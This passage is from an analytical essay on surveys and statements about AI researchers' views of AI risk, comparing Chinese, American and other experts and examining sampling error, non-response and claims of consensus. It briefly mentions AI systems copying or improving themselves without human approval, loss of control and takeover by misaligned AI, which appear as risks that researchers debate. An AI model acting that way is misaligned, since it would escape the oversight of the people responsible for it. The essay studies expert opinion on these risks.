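The statement is also a poor guide to American opinion. One signatory at Anthropic commented "as a foreign national", and many others may have grown up or studied abroad. The smaller number of Chinese signatures is weak evidence of Chinese opinion, because the organisers sought support from employees of frontier companies for a request to Washington, and a professor in Beijing who agreed with the statement about the risks would have had no way to sign.

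In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Chinese experts told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the whole American debate was about containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

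These reactions reveal little about how dangerous Chinese researchers think AI is. A researcher in Beijing might favour a slowdown but reject Amodei's plan because it would cut off her laboratory's supply of chips. Two days before Qi's article, the same newspaper quoted a Chinese expert who said that no winner could escape the risks of AI and that countries had to cooperate (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). President Trump's refusal to slow down is similarly poor evidence of what American researchers think.

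Comments at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 are closer to direct evidence. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and that rules should make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold back the technology (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). The Chinese experts who rejected a slowdown also supported safety measures and global cooperation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

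Gao's opposition to a slowdown is compatible with the majority answers in Zeng and Sun's survey, that people should develop strong AI and that it poses existential risks, because someone can oppose a slowdown without thinking that AI is safe. Gao sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, so it is hard to know how much he was giving his own opinion and how much he was defending government policy.

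Impressions of Chinese opinion can also differ greatly depending on which report of an event someone reads. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), an article on the same forum for the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the dispute over a slowdown. It instead quotes Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the host university, as saying that the question for AI has changed from what it can do to what it should do.

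### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Some of China's most senior computer scientists have publicly warned about extreme risks from AI. In 2023 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

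At the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in London in 2026, participants warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They also mentioned the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

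These statements show that some researchers outside the West also worry about losing control of AI. But the five meetings are not independent samples of Chinese opinion. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and he also signed in London, so adding up the signatures would count him at least four times.

Yao and Zeng also appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It includes a warning from Yao about existential risks and one from Zeng, who co-authored the Chinese survey, telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Zeng also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. MIRI set out to find encouraging examples, so the collection can't show how many Chinese researchers disagree with Yao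 and Zeng.

Concern also extends to industry. Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai, was among the first people to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international call for limits on dangerous AI, according to its *Individual Signatories* list.

Yao and Zeng have both talked publicly about extinction, although their government wants rapid development. Both are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to the July 2026 version of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), so an official role evidently does not stop a scientist from raising the subject. A junior researcher who depends on a state grant may feel less free to do so than Yao, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

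Employers in the United States can have a similar influence, making it easier or harder for staff to voice concern about AI. An Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, while a colleague who thought the danger exaggerated had more reason to keep quiet. At a company whose managers opposed the statement, worried employees would have taken a risk by signing. Two companies could therefore produce very different numbers of signatures even if their staff held the same private opinions.

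## Whether the differences survive error, non-response and time

Claims that groups of researchers differ have to rest on the surveys, because statements and quotations can't show how common a view is. The gap a survey finds can be wrong because of chance, because the people who replied differ from those who didn't, or because opinions have changed since the survey. Chance is the easiest to check, since a formula gives the likely size of the error it causes.

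### Chance

The UCL team wrote to a random 60% of the authors on its list, and a different 60% would have given slightly different percentages. The standard error measures how large this kind of error typically is. For a gap between two groups with shares p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Take the gap over existential risk, which 5% of believers in AGI's inevitability and 1% of doubters named as their main worry. If the 3,718 people who answered the open question split over AGI like the whole sample, about 1,900 of them were believers and 890 were doubters:

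√( 0.05 × 0.95/1,900 + 0.01 × 0.99/890 ) ≈ 0.006

The standard error is 0.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, so here it is 4 points plus or minus 1.2, or about 3 to 5 points. If the team repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

Because of rounding, the published 5% could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, and the 1% anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. This widens the plausible range for the gap to about 2 to 6 points, which is still well above zero. The ratio is much less certain than the gap, because only about nine doubters named existential risk. Believers were five times as likely to name it in this sample, but the true figure could be anywhere from two and a half to ten times.

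The UCL data include roughly 940 respondents in the United States and 300 in China. By the same formula, the margin of error on the difference between the two countries' views on fast development would be about six points, so a ten-point difference would be detectable.

### 255 possible comparisons

A p value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. O'Donovan and colleagues called a gap significant if its p value was below 0.05. At that threshold, an average of one in twenty comparisons between groups that do not differ will look significant.

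The team had 51 categories of worry and five ways to divide the sample, which makes 255 possible comparisons. If it had tested them all, about 13 would appear statistically significant by chance alone. The real number of chance results is probably lower, because the team ran only some of the tests, without saying how many, and some categories are too small for the test to detect much. For example, only 0.1% of answers, about four people, were about public participation.

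A simple safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

0.05 ÷ 255 ≈ 0.0002

The gap over existential risk is easily significant at the corrected threshold. The paper gives no p value for it, but the published percentages imply one of about 0.0000002, or 0.00006 with the least favourable rounding. The evidence for the eight-point gap between believers and doubters over hype is stronger still. The two-point gap between people in firms and everyone else over jobs has a p value of about 0.05, which misses the corrected threshold however the percentages were rounded.

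Repeating a survey guards against chance findings better than any statistical correction does. ESPAI's Asian group expected HLMI significantly sooner than its North American group in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If region made no difference, all three surveys would give a significant result in the same direction about once in 32,000 attempts. The link between belief in AGI's inevitability and existential worry comes from a single survey.

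#### Three identical p values

O'Donovan and colleagues report p = 0.00002 for three comparisons. The groups and percentages differ, so it is unlikely that all three p-values are correct.

Checking the differences requires an estimate of each group's size. According to the paper, 23% of respondents worked in industry or the public sector, so people in firms wrote at most about 855 of the answers. The table uses that maximum, which makes the p values as small as possible. The last column also accounts for how often each worry appeared in the full set of answers.

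| Worry | Groups | Published shares | p value from those shares | Smallest p value that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | AGI believers and doubters | 5% and 2% | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |
| Hype | In firms and elsewhere | 7% and 4% | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Environment | In firms and elsewhere | 0% and 2% | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |

Rounding can explain the mismatch for privacy. If the true shares were 5.2% and 1.8%, for example, the p value would be about 0.00002.

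It can't explain the other two. For the environment, the published 2% must be higher than the actual rate. Only 1.3% of all answers mentioned it, so the rate outside firms was at most about 1.75%, even if nobody in a firm mentioned it. For hype, the reported value would fit only if the comparison excluded public-sector respondents and they named hype about twice as often as people in firms did. A copying error seems more likely.

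The error matters little under the ordinary threshold of 0.05, which all three comparisons still pass, but it matters more under the corrected threshold of 0.0002. The reported p-values are a tenth of the corrected threshold, while the recalculated ones for hype and privacy are about equal to it. The difference over privacy, which is hard to explain anyway, is therefore less secure than the paper suggests.

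### Significance and size

A tiny p value shows that a gap is probably real, but it doesn't measure the gap's size. With 100,000 people in each of two groups, a difference between 50% and 50.5% would be statistically significant, while a difference of 25 points might not be with only 25 people in each.

The evidence for the gap over existential risk is strong, but the gap is modest. Belief that AGI is inevitable accounts for only about 1% of the variation in whether a respondent named existential risk, and 95% of believers named something else. Knowing a researcher's view of AGI therefore helps very little in guessing their main worry.

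The gap matters more to an organiser looking for people whose main worry is existential risk. The organiser would find about 50 among 1,000 believers and 10 among 1,000 doubters, so people at a conference that attracted mostly doubters would hear much less about extinction.

### Uneven response

The standard error measures only random variation from sampling. It doesn't account for differences between people who reply and people who don't, and more than nine in ten of those invited to the UCL survey didn't reply.

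Non-response does not always distort a comparison. If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply everywhere, every group looks too worried, and most of the difference between groups remains. The trouble starts when the bias is stronger in one group than in another. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers in each of three countries:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
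| Worried, of the 1,000 invited | 250 | 250 | 400 |
| Response rate of the worried | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Response rate of the unworried | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Worried people who reply | 25 | 50 | 40 |
| Unworried people who reply | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| **Worried share in the results** | **25%** | **40%** | **40%** |

The survey shows a 15-point gap between A and B, although they are equally worried, and no gap between B and C, although they actually differ by 15 points. Inviting ten times as many people would not help, because it would produce the same percentages with smaller margins of error.

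The distortion follows a simple rule if one uses odds, the number of worried people divided by the number of unworried people:

odds among respondents = odds among those invited × (response rate of the worried ÷ response rate of the unworried)

In country B, 250 people are worried and 750 are not, so the true odds of being worried are 1/3. Worried people reply twice as often, which doubles the odds in the results to 2/3, so 40% of respondents are worried.

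This rule lets us calculate how uneven response rates would have to be to create a gap between groups that don't really differ. In the UCL survey, the odds of naming existential risk were about 5.2 times as high among believers as among doubters. Suppose the two groups were really the same, and doubters replied at the same rate whatever their main worry was. To produce this gap, believers who worried most about existential risk would have to have replied at about five times the rate of other believers. Such a large difference is hard to explain, so non-response probably did not create the gap, though it could have changed its size.

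Non-response could much more easily explain ESPAI's regional gap over extinction risk. The median answer was 10% in Asia and 5% in North America and Europe, but the shares who answered at least 10% may differ by only a few points. If those shares were 52% in Asia and 48% in the other regions, the odds of such an answer would differ by a factor of 1.17. The whole gap could then arise if researchers in Asia who answered at least 10% were just 17% more likely to reply than those who answered less, with no such difference in the other regions, and a bias that small can't be ruled out.

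### The dispute over who answers ESPAI

Some of the people invited to take ESPAI have explained why they didn't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she doesn't usually answer strangers who email to ask for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted people who get less email or want to be heard, "so more junior people". She also objected that the survey's list of venues left out the main AI ethics conferences.

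Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the questions and declined to take the survey because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear AI will destroy humanity. He pointed out that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

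These complaints affect the results differently. Mitchell's absence biases the answers only if busy, senior people hold unusual views. Dietterich's refusal is more worrying for comparisons by belief about AGI, because it came from an opinion on the survey's subject. If others who doubt that HLMI will ever exist also refused, the doubters who remain in the sample may not be typical. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) similarly feared that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey.

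Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replies that the invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. She adds that 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey in 2023 left without answering anything, and that only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Half of the respondents also saw questions on everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction, according to AI Impacts.

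The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. This check partly supports Mitchell, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to people's estimates of extremely bad outcomes. The share of women among those who replied was 66% of the share among those who did not, and women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Their underrepresentation can't have changed the overall results much, because only about one in ten people in either group were women.

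Grace's strongest argument is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the extinction question, the same as everyone else. People who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm about it.

That is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the median of 5%. It is weaker evidence that the answers as a whole are unbiased, because the median can stay the same even if many answers change. Grace and colleagues also stress that only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal". In their tables, however, 1,113 people chose either that category or the one below it, "thought enough to have my own views". They made up about 41% of those who answered the question on HLMI's long-run effects, so a large part of the sample already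 had an opinion.

AI Impacts accepts that some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024, the team asked non-respondents why they hadn't responded. Only 12 answered, and two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. A very small informal poll suggested that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals. Grace thinks this is unlikely and would matter little even if true.

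A rough calculation supports her on the second point. In 2023, 10% of non-respondents were about 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them had put the chance of extinction at zero, and the other non-respondents had answered as the respondents did, the share giving extinction at least a 10% chance on the question about AI advances in general would have fallen from 47% to 43%. The finding that many researchers take extinction seriously would still hold.

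However, four points could be enough to affect a comparison between regions. Adding the objectors' answers might bring the Asian median down to 5% if most of them had studied in Asia, but if most had studied elsewhere, the true gap is wider than the published one.

A lower response rate in one region does not by itself bias the comparison between regions. People who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that an unbiased survey would show earlier HLMI dates and more risk. Correcting for this would raise Asia's share of respondents from about 39% to 46% and bring the worldwide HLMI date forward by less than a year. It would not change the gap between regions, because it changes each region's share of respondents but not their answers.

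The best test of non-response bias would be an experiment like the one AI Impacts suggests, which would pay some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents hold different views. Running it separately in each region would also show whether the bias differs between regions. The UCL team reports no comparison with people who did not reply, so non-response bias in its survey is even harder for outsiders to judge.

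### What else varies with region

Even without response bias, a difference in opinion between two countries' researchers may have little to do with region. The researchers can also differ in age, employer or subfield, and any of these could explain the gap.

Another factor can explain a regional difference only if it varies between regions and also affects the answers. In ESPAI's 2023 data, neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on HLMI dates. This is some evidence that neither explains the regional gap in those dates, although each check included only a little over 200 people. Subfield is harder to measure, but publication venue is a rough guide to it. Forecasts from people who had published at the two original machine-learning conferences differed by about three months from those of people who had published only at the four added venues, which cover a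 wider range of AI. A different mix of subfields is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 11 years.

The evidence on employers is less reassuring, because surveys reach few people in companies. The share of people in industry among those who replied to ESPAI was only 61% of the share among those who did not. In the UCL survey, at most 980 of the 4,260 respondents worked outside universities and research organisations. That is fewer than the 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the surveys could be missing a large group.

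The gap in coverage could affect some countries more than others, because a survey that reaches professors but misses company staff leaves out more of the field in countries where companies build the leading systems. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as companies take over more of AI research and encourage secrecy.

Language also complicates any comparison with China. The UCL team got few answers from China with its English questionnaire, and those who answered may not be typical. Chinese researchers who publish in English and are willing to fill in a British university's English questionnaire may have more international careers and contacts than their colleagues. Their views might therefore be closer to those of Western researchers, which would make the countries look more alike than they are. A larger sample recruited in the same way would not remove this bias.

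*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* avoided the language problem but covered only people in China. Nobody has put the same questions to comparable samples in China and the United States, each in its own language. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey asking American and Chinese experts which risks they believe in and how to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but also some unexpected agreement between the two groups.

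### Asking a different group of experts

Who counts as an expert can matter much more than region. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

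The table compares this with ESPAI and a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues summarise. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

| Group | Year | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| ESPAI, first degree in North America or Europe | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
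| ESPAI, first degree in Asia | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |
| 59 safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the tournament asked only about extinction, the summit's question did not mention AI, and more than three years separate the first survey from the last. Still, the highest figure is 66 times the lowest, while ESPAI's regions differ by a factor of two. Choosing different respondents could therefore produce a high or low figure without changing the regional mix.

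People rarely build a career on reducing a risk they consider negligible, so the invitation list had already selected for high estimates, as the organisers acknowledge. The 25% therefore can't be treated as a better-informed version of ESPAI's 5%. The AGI dates have the same problem, since a person who expected AGI in two centuries would have had little reason to attend. The safety leaders' median date was 2033, and none of them chose a date after 2045.

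Almost everyone in the group expected AGI within twenty years, but they disagreed widely about risk. Their 59 estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation and is just short of significance in a group this small. The narrow range of expected dates also makes any link harder to detect. The result still fits the evidence from Field's survey that expecting AGI is only part of what makes someone fear it.

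People's AGI timelines were more closely tied to what they wanted to do. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of people), while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

### How quickly opinions move

The main comparisons by region and by belief about AGI come from fieldwork in October 2023 and the summer of 2024, and opinions can change a lot in less time than has passed since then. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, ESPAI's worldwide date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year in the previous six. That shift is larger than the 11-year gap between the Asian group and everyone else.

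ESPAI mostly asks different people each time, so some of the change could come from who replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem because it goes back to the same people. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average forecasts:

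| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These small changes altered the gaps between groups. In the nine months after the first survey, the difference between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 points, while the difference between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 points.

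Individual forecasts also changed more than the averages show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Most of these changes cancelled out in the averages. A gap between two regions could likewise stay the same for years while many people in both changed their views.

The panel's scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do good or harm, and the institute's summary does not divide the experts by region. The survey does show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. The panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. All three groups gave median answers between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published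 a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more obvious. The evidence so far is mixed. In ESPAI, the gap between regions' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, measured in years, seems to have narrowed between 2016 and 2023, but the panel shows one gap closing and another widening.

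A gap between believers and doubters in AGI can also change without anyone becoming more or less worried, because people can move from one group to the other. In 2024, a quarter of UCL's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable, and the published figures suggest that about 2.4% of them named existential risk. Suppose that recent progress has since persuaded all of them that AGI is inevitable, but that their main worries are the same as before. The rate among believers would then be:

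(0.51 × 5% + 0.25 × 2.4%) ÷ 0.76 ≈ 4.1%

If less worried researchers joined the believers, while the believers of 2024 stayed exactly as worried about extinction as before, the gap between believers and doubters would shrink from four points to about three. A new survey of different people would make it look as if believers had become less worried. The UCL team could see that the group's membership had changed, and not its original members' views, only by surveying the original respondents again.

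## What the differences mean for claims of expert consensus

A journalist who writes that experts agree about the danger of AI could mean that they think the risk of catastrophe is too large to ignore, that they give similar estimates of its size, or that they rank it above other concerns. Each claim needs different evidence. The first requires a large majority in every major group to put the risk above a stated threshold. The second requires estimates that are close together and stay close when the wording or the group changes. A majority above a threshold isn't enough to show this, because answers of 2% and 60% are both above 1%. The third requires respondents to compare the same concerns and put them in a similar order.

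### Consensus in climate research

Climate research has the best-known measurements of scientific consensus. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, 82% of whom thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among respondents who specialised in climate and published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) agreed. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of almost 12,000 papers. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of global warming, but 97% of the rest endorsed the view that humans were causing it.

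These results are convincing because the claim was narrow, agreement was close to unanimous and rose with relevant expertise, and two methods with different weaknesses gave similar answers. The consensus on the cause does not extend to exact numbers. In 2021, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The consensus also doesn't settle whether climate change matters more than poverty or war, a question that depends partly on values.

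Deciding whose expertise counts is harder for AI than for climate change. Climate specialists work with temperature records and physical models that others can check, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. AI safety researchers may be the closest equivalent to climate specialists, but many of them chose the job because they were already worried about AI.

### How the surveys measure up

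Grace and colleagues call an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, a "nontrivial possibility" for anyone who gives it at least a 5% chance. By that standard, 58% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents thought the risk was nontrivial if HLMI is ever built. The share depends heavily on the threshold:

| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Above 0% | At least 64% |
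| 5% or more | 58% |
| 10% or more | 38% |
| 25% or more | About 10% |

A majority of 58% is far from the near-unanimity among climate specialists. But 5% is a high threshold for taking a risk seriously. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, so some of the other 42% probably also thought the risk was too large to ignore.

The first claim is fairly stable across groups. In every region and sector that AI Impacts checked, at least half of the researchers put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Results for higher thresholds are less stable. The share who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, too large a drop to attribute to chance. However, the medians on the separate extinction questions did not change between those years.

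The surveys don't support the second claim. On the most widely used extinction question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points around a median of 5%. The lower end of that range must be between 0% and 5%, so the upper end must be between 19% and 24%. Researchers in the top quarter therefore gave answers at least 3.8 times as high as the median, a disagreement that an average would hide.

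Researchers also have no consensus on which risk matters most. Few in the UCL survey put existential risk first, but even the most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6% of answers.

The Center for AI Safety's well-known *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls for treating extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI experts signed it, but a list of signatures can't show what share of the field agrees. The wording also leaves room for other priorities, so a researcher who worries most about misinformation could sign it without contradiction.

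### Why 3% and 38% to 51% can both be right

AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, and the UCL team draw very different conclusions about what researchers think. AI Impacts argues that thousands of researchers, taken together, see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, and that this holds across four differently worded questions. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

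O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of their respondents named existential risk as their main worry. They call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. In their view, researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

A hypothetical computer-vision researcher in Toronto answers both surveys. In ESPAI, she puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%. She has no firm view, but thinks it would be rash to rule it out. In the UCL survey, where she has to name the one thing that most worries her about AI, she writes about fake videos in elections. She has already seen such videos, knows people who believed them, and expects more at the next election. She thinks extinction is unlikely and far off.

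A researcher can sincerely give existential catastrophe from AI a 10% chance or more and still name something else as her main worry. She would be among the 38% to 51% in one survey and the 97% in the UCL survey. If the two samples represent the same population, many researchers must hold both views. Out of 100 researchers, at least 38 would give a 10% chance or more and only three or four would name existential risk as their main worry, so at least 34 of the 38 would have a different one. Including related worries about alignment and powerful AI would raise the UCL count to about ten, which would still leave at least 28.

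A researcher can really believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, but people don't usually worry in proportion to expected harm. Someone can know that heart disease is the most likely cause of her death and still worry more about losing her job next month. The researcher's 10% could also include futures in which people survive but lose control, which may frighten the researcher less than extinction.

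ESPAI found the same gap between taking a risk seriously and giving it priority. Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem to respondents as the danger that an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. When they rated eleven scenarios, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The two surveys therefore partly agree on which risks trouble researchers most.

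Both teams' conclusions can go further than their data support. ESPAI's numbers do not show that most researchers consider extinction the most pressing problem in AI, and the UCL figure does not show that they consider it negligible. The "normal technology" reading is also hard to reconcile with the fact that 51% of respondents to the UCL survey said AGI is inevitable.

### Whether to ask for probabilities

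The teams disagree partly about method, since O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs ESPAI.

Their objection applies better to the way people report the results than to the questions. Respondents can express doubt when asked for a probability, but not when asked to name their main worry. In 2023, 68% of ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers show a great deal of uncertainty, which readers can't see when a headline gives only the median.

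The objection is stronger when applied to the precision of the estimates. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the ordinary question. If researchers react the same way, a 5% answer may mean little more than "unlikely, but possible".

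AI Impacts doubts that the effect is so large among researchers. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably come across other rare risks, gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. As far as AI Impacts knows, the experiment has produced this result only once.

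These are good reasons to think that a researcher who answers 5% does not mean one in a million, but weaker reasons to distinguish 5% from 2%. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates and following them up with more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact figures.

### Changing who is in the sample

If survey results depended mostly on where respondents came from, a claim about "AI researchers" would really be a claim about the regional mix of the sample. The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose 50% of researchers who studied in Asia give extinction at least a 10% chance, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the Asian group makes up 20% of the sample, the overall share is:

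0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 40% = 42%

If the Asian group makes up 50% of the sample, it is:

0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 40% = 45%

More than doubling the Asian share moves the result by only three points. The change equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in their share, here 10 points × 0.30. The real effect could be even smaller, because the published regional medians of 10% and 5% are compatible with a gap of only a few points.

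Belief about AGI could make a bigger difference. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 60% of people who think AGI is inevitable give extinction at least a 10% chance, compared with 20% of those who don't:

| Hypothetical groups | First group is 20% of the sample | First group is 50% of the sample | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia (50%) and elsewhere (40%) | 42% | 45% | 3 points |
| Believe AGI is inevitable (60%) and do not (20%) | 28% | 40% | 12 points |

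The 40-point gap is hypothetical, but UCL figures show a similar contrast on another question. Existential risk was the main worry of 5% of believers and 1% of doubters. In a sample made up only of these two groups, raising the believers' share from 20% to 50% would raise the overall share with this main worry from 1.8% to 3.0%. That is an increase of only 1.2 percentage points, but a relative increase of two-thirds, compared with about a fourteenth in the hypothetical regional example.

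A survey team can unintentionally skew the mix of beliefs about AGI in its sample. It might recruit at a workshop on advanced AI, where most people expect AGI, or from a professional society whose members doubt that current methods can produce it. Neither sample would look unusual in a table of respondents' countries, ages and employers.

An imbalance between researchers who believe in AGI and those who doubt it is harder to correct than a regional one. If a survey has too few respondents from Asia, analysts can count published AI researchers by region and give the Asian answers more weight. But the only figures for how many AI researchers believe in AGI come from the surveys themselves, so analysts have no independent figure to adjust to. Reporting the results separately for believers and doubters would at least let readers see how much the overall result depends on the share of each group.

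### How much weight researchers' opinions deserve

Even a representative survey would only show what researchers think. Drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it. Those people know which experiments failed and which results depend on luck, while people who rely on their work see mainly the finished product. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that we should be sceptical of confident assessments from people with a political or financial stake.

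Their survey doesn't measure how certain each respondent was, but ESPAI's data could. Someone whose 10% and 90% dates for HLMI are five years apart is much more certain than someone whose dates are seventy years apart. Comparing people who build the leading systems with those who only use them would test the idea directly.

It is also unclear who is closest to the technology. In interviews by Field and colleagues, staff at frontier companies were more convinced than academics that steady progress would lead to automated AI research. If company staff count as the closest group, this is the opposite of what the certainty trough predicts, although their employers' commercial interests may have influenced their views.

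If the researchers closest to AI are the least certain, their uncertainty is not reassuring, because a person who doesn't know what a technology will do can't confidently rule out a disaster. The UCL team's hypothesis therefore fits ESPAI's finding that most researchers give catastrophe some probability, although the team objects to how ESPAI measured it.

Another objection is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its effects. An aircraft engineer can say whether a new engine will work, but has no special knowledge of how cheap flights will change tourism or spread disease. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that ESPAI's lead author thinks researchers' forecasts are only weak evidence.

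The importance of this objection depends on the question. An estimate of extinction risk combines several judgements. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, a 40% chance that its developers then fail to control it, and a 25% chance that governments and others fail to contain the damage:

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 5%

If a colleague agrees with the first two numbers but puts the third at 75%, his total is 15%. The totals differ because the two disagree about governments, on which neither has any special expertise, but the difference would look like a disagreement about AI. Researchers' opinions deserve the most weight on what AI systems will be able to do, somewhat less on whether people can control them, and no more than other informed people's on how institutions will respond. If surveys asked about each step separately, readers could weigh the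 answers this way.

### The forecasting record

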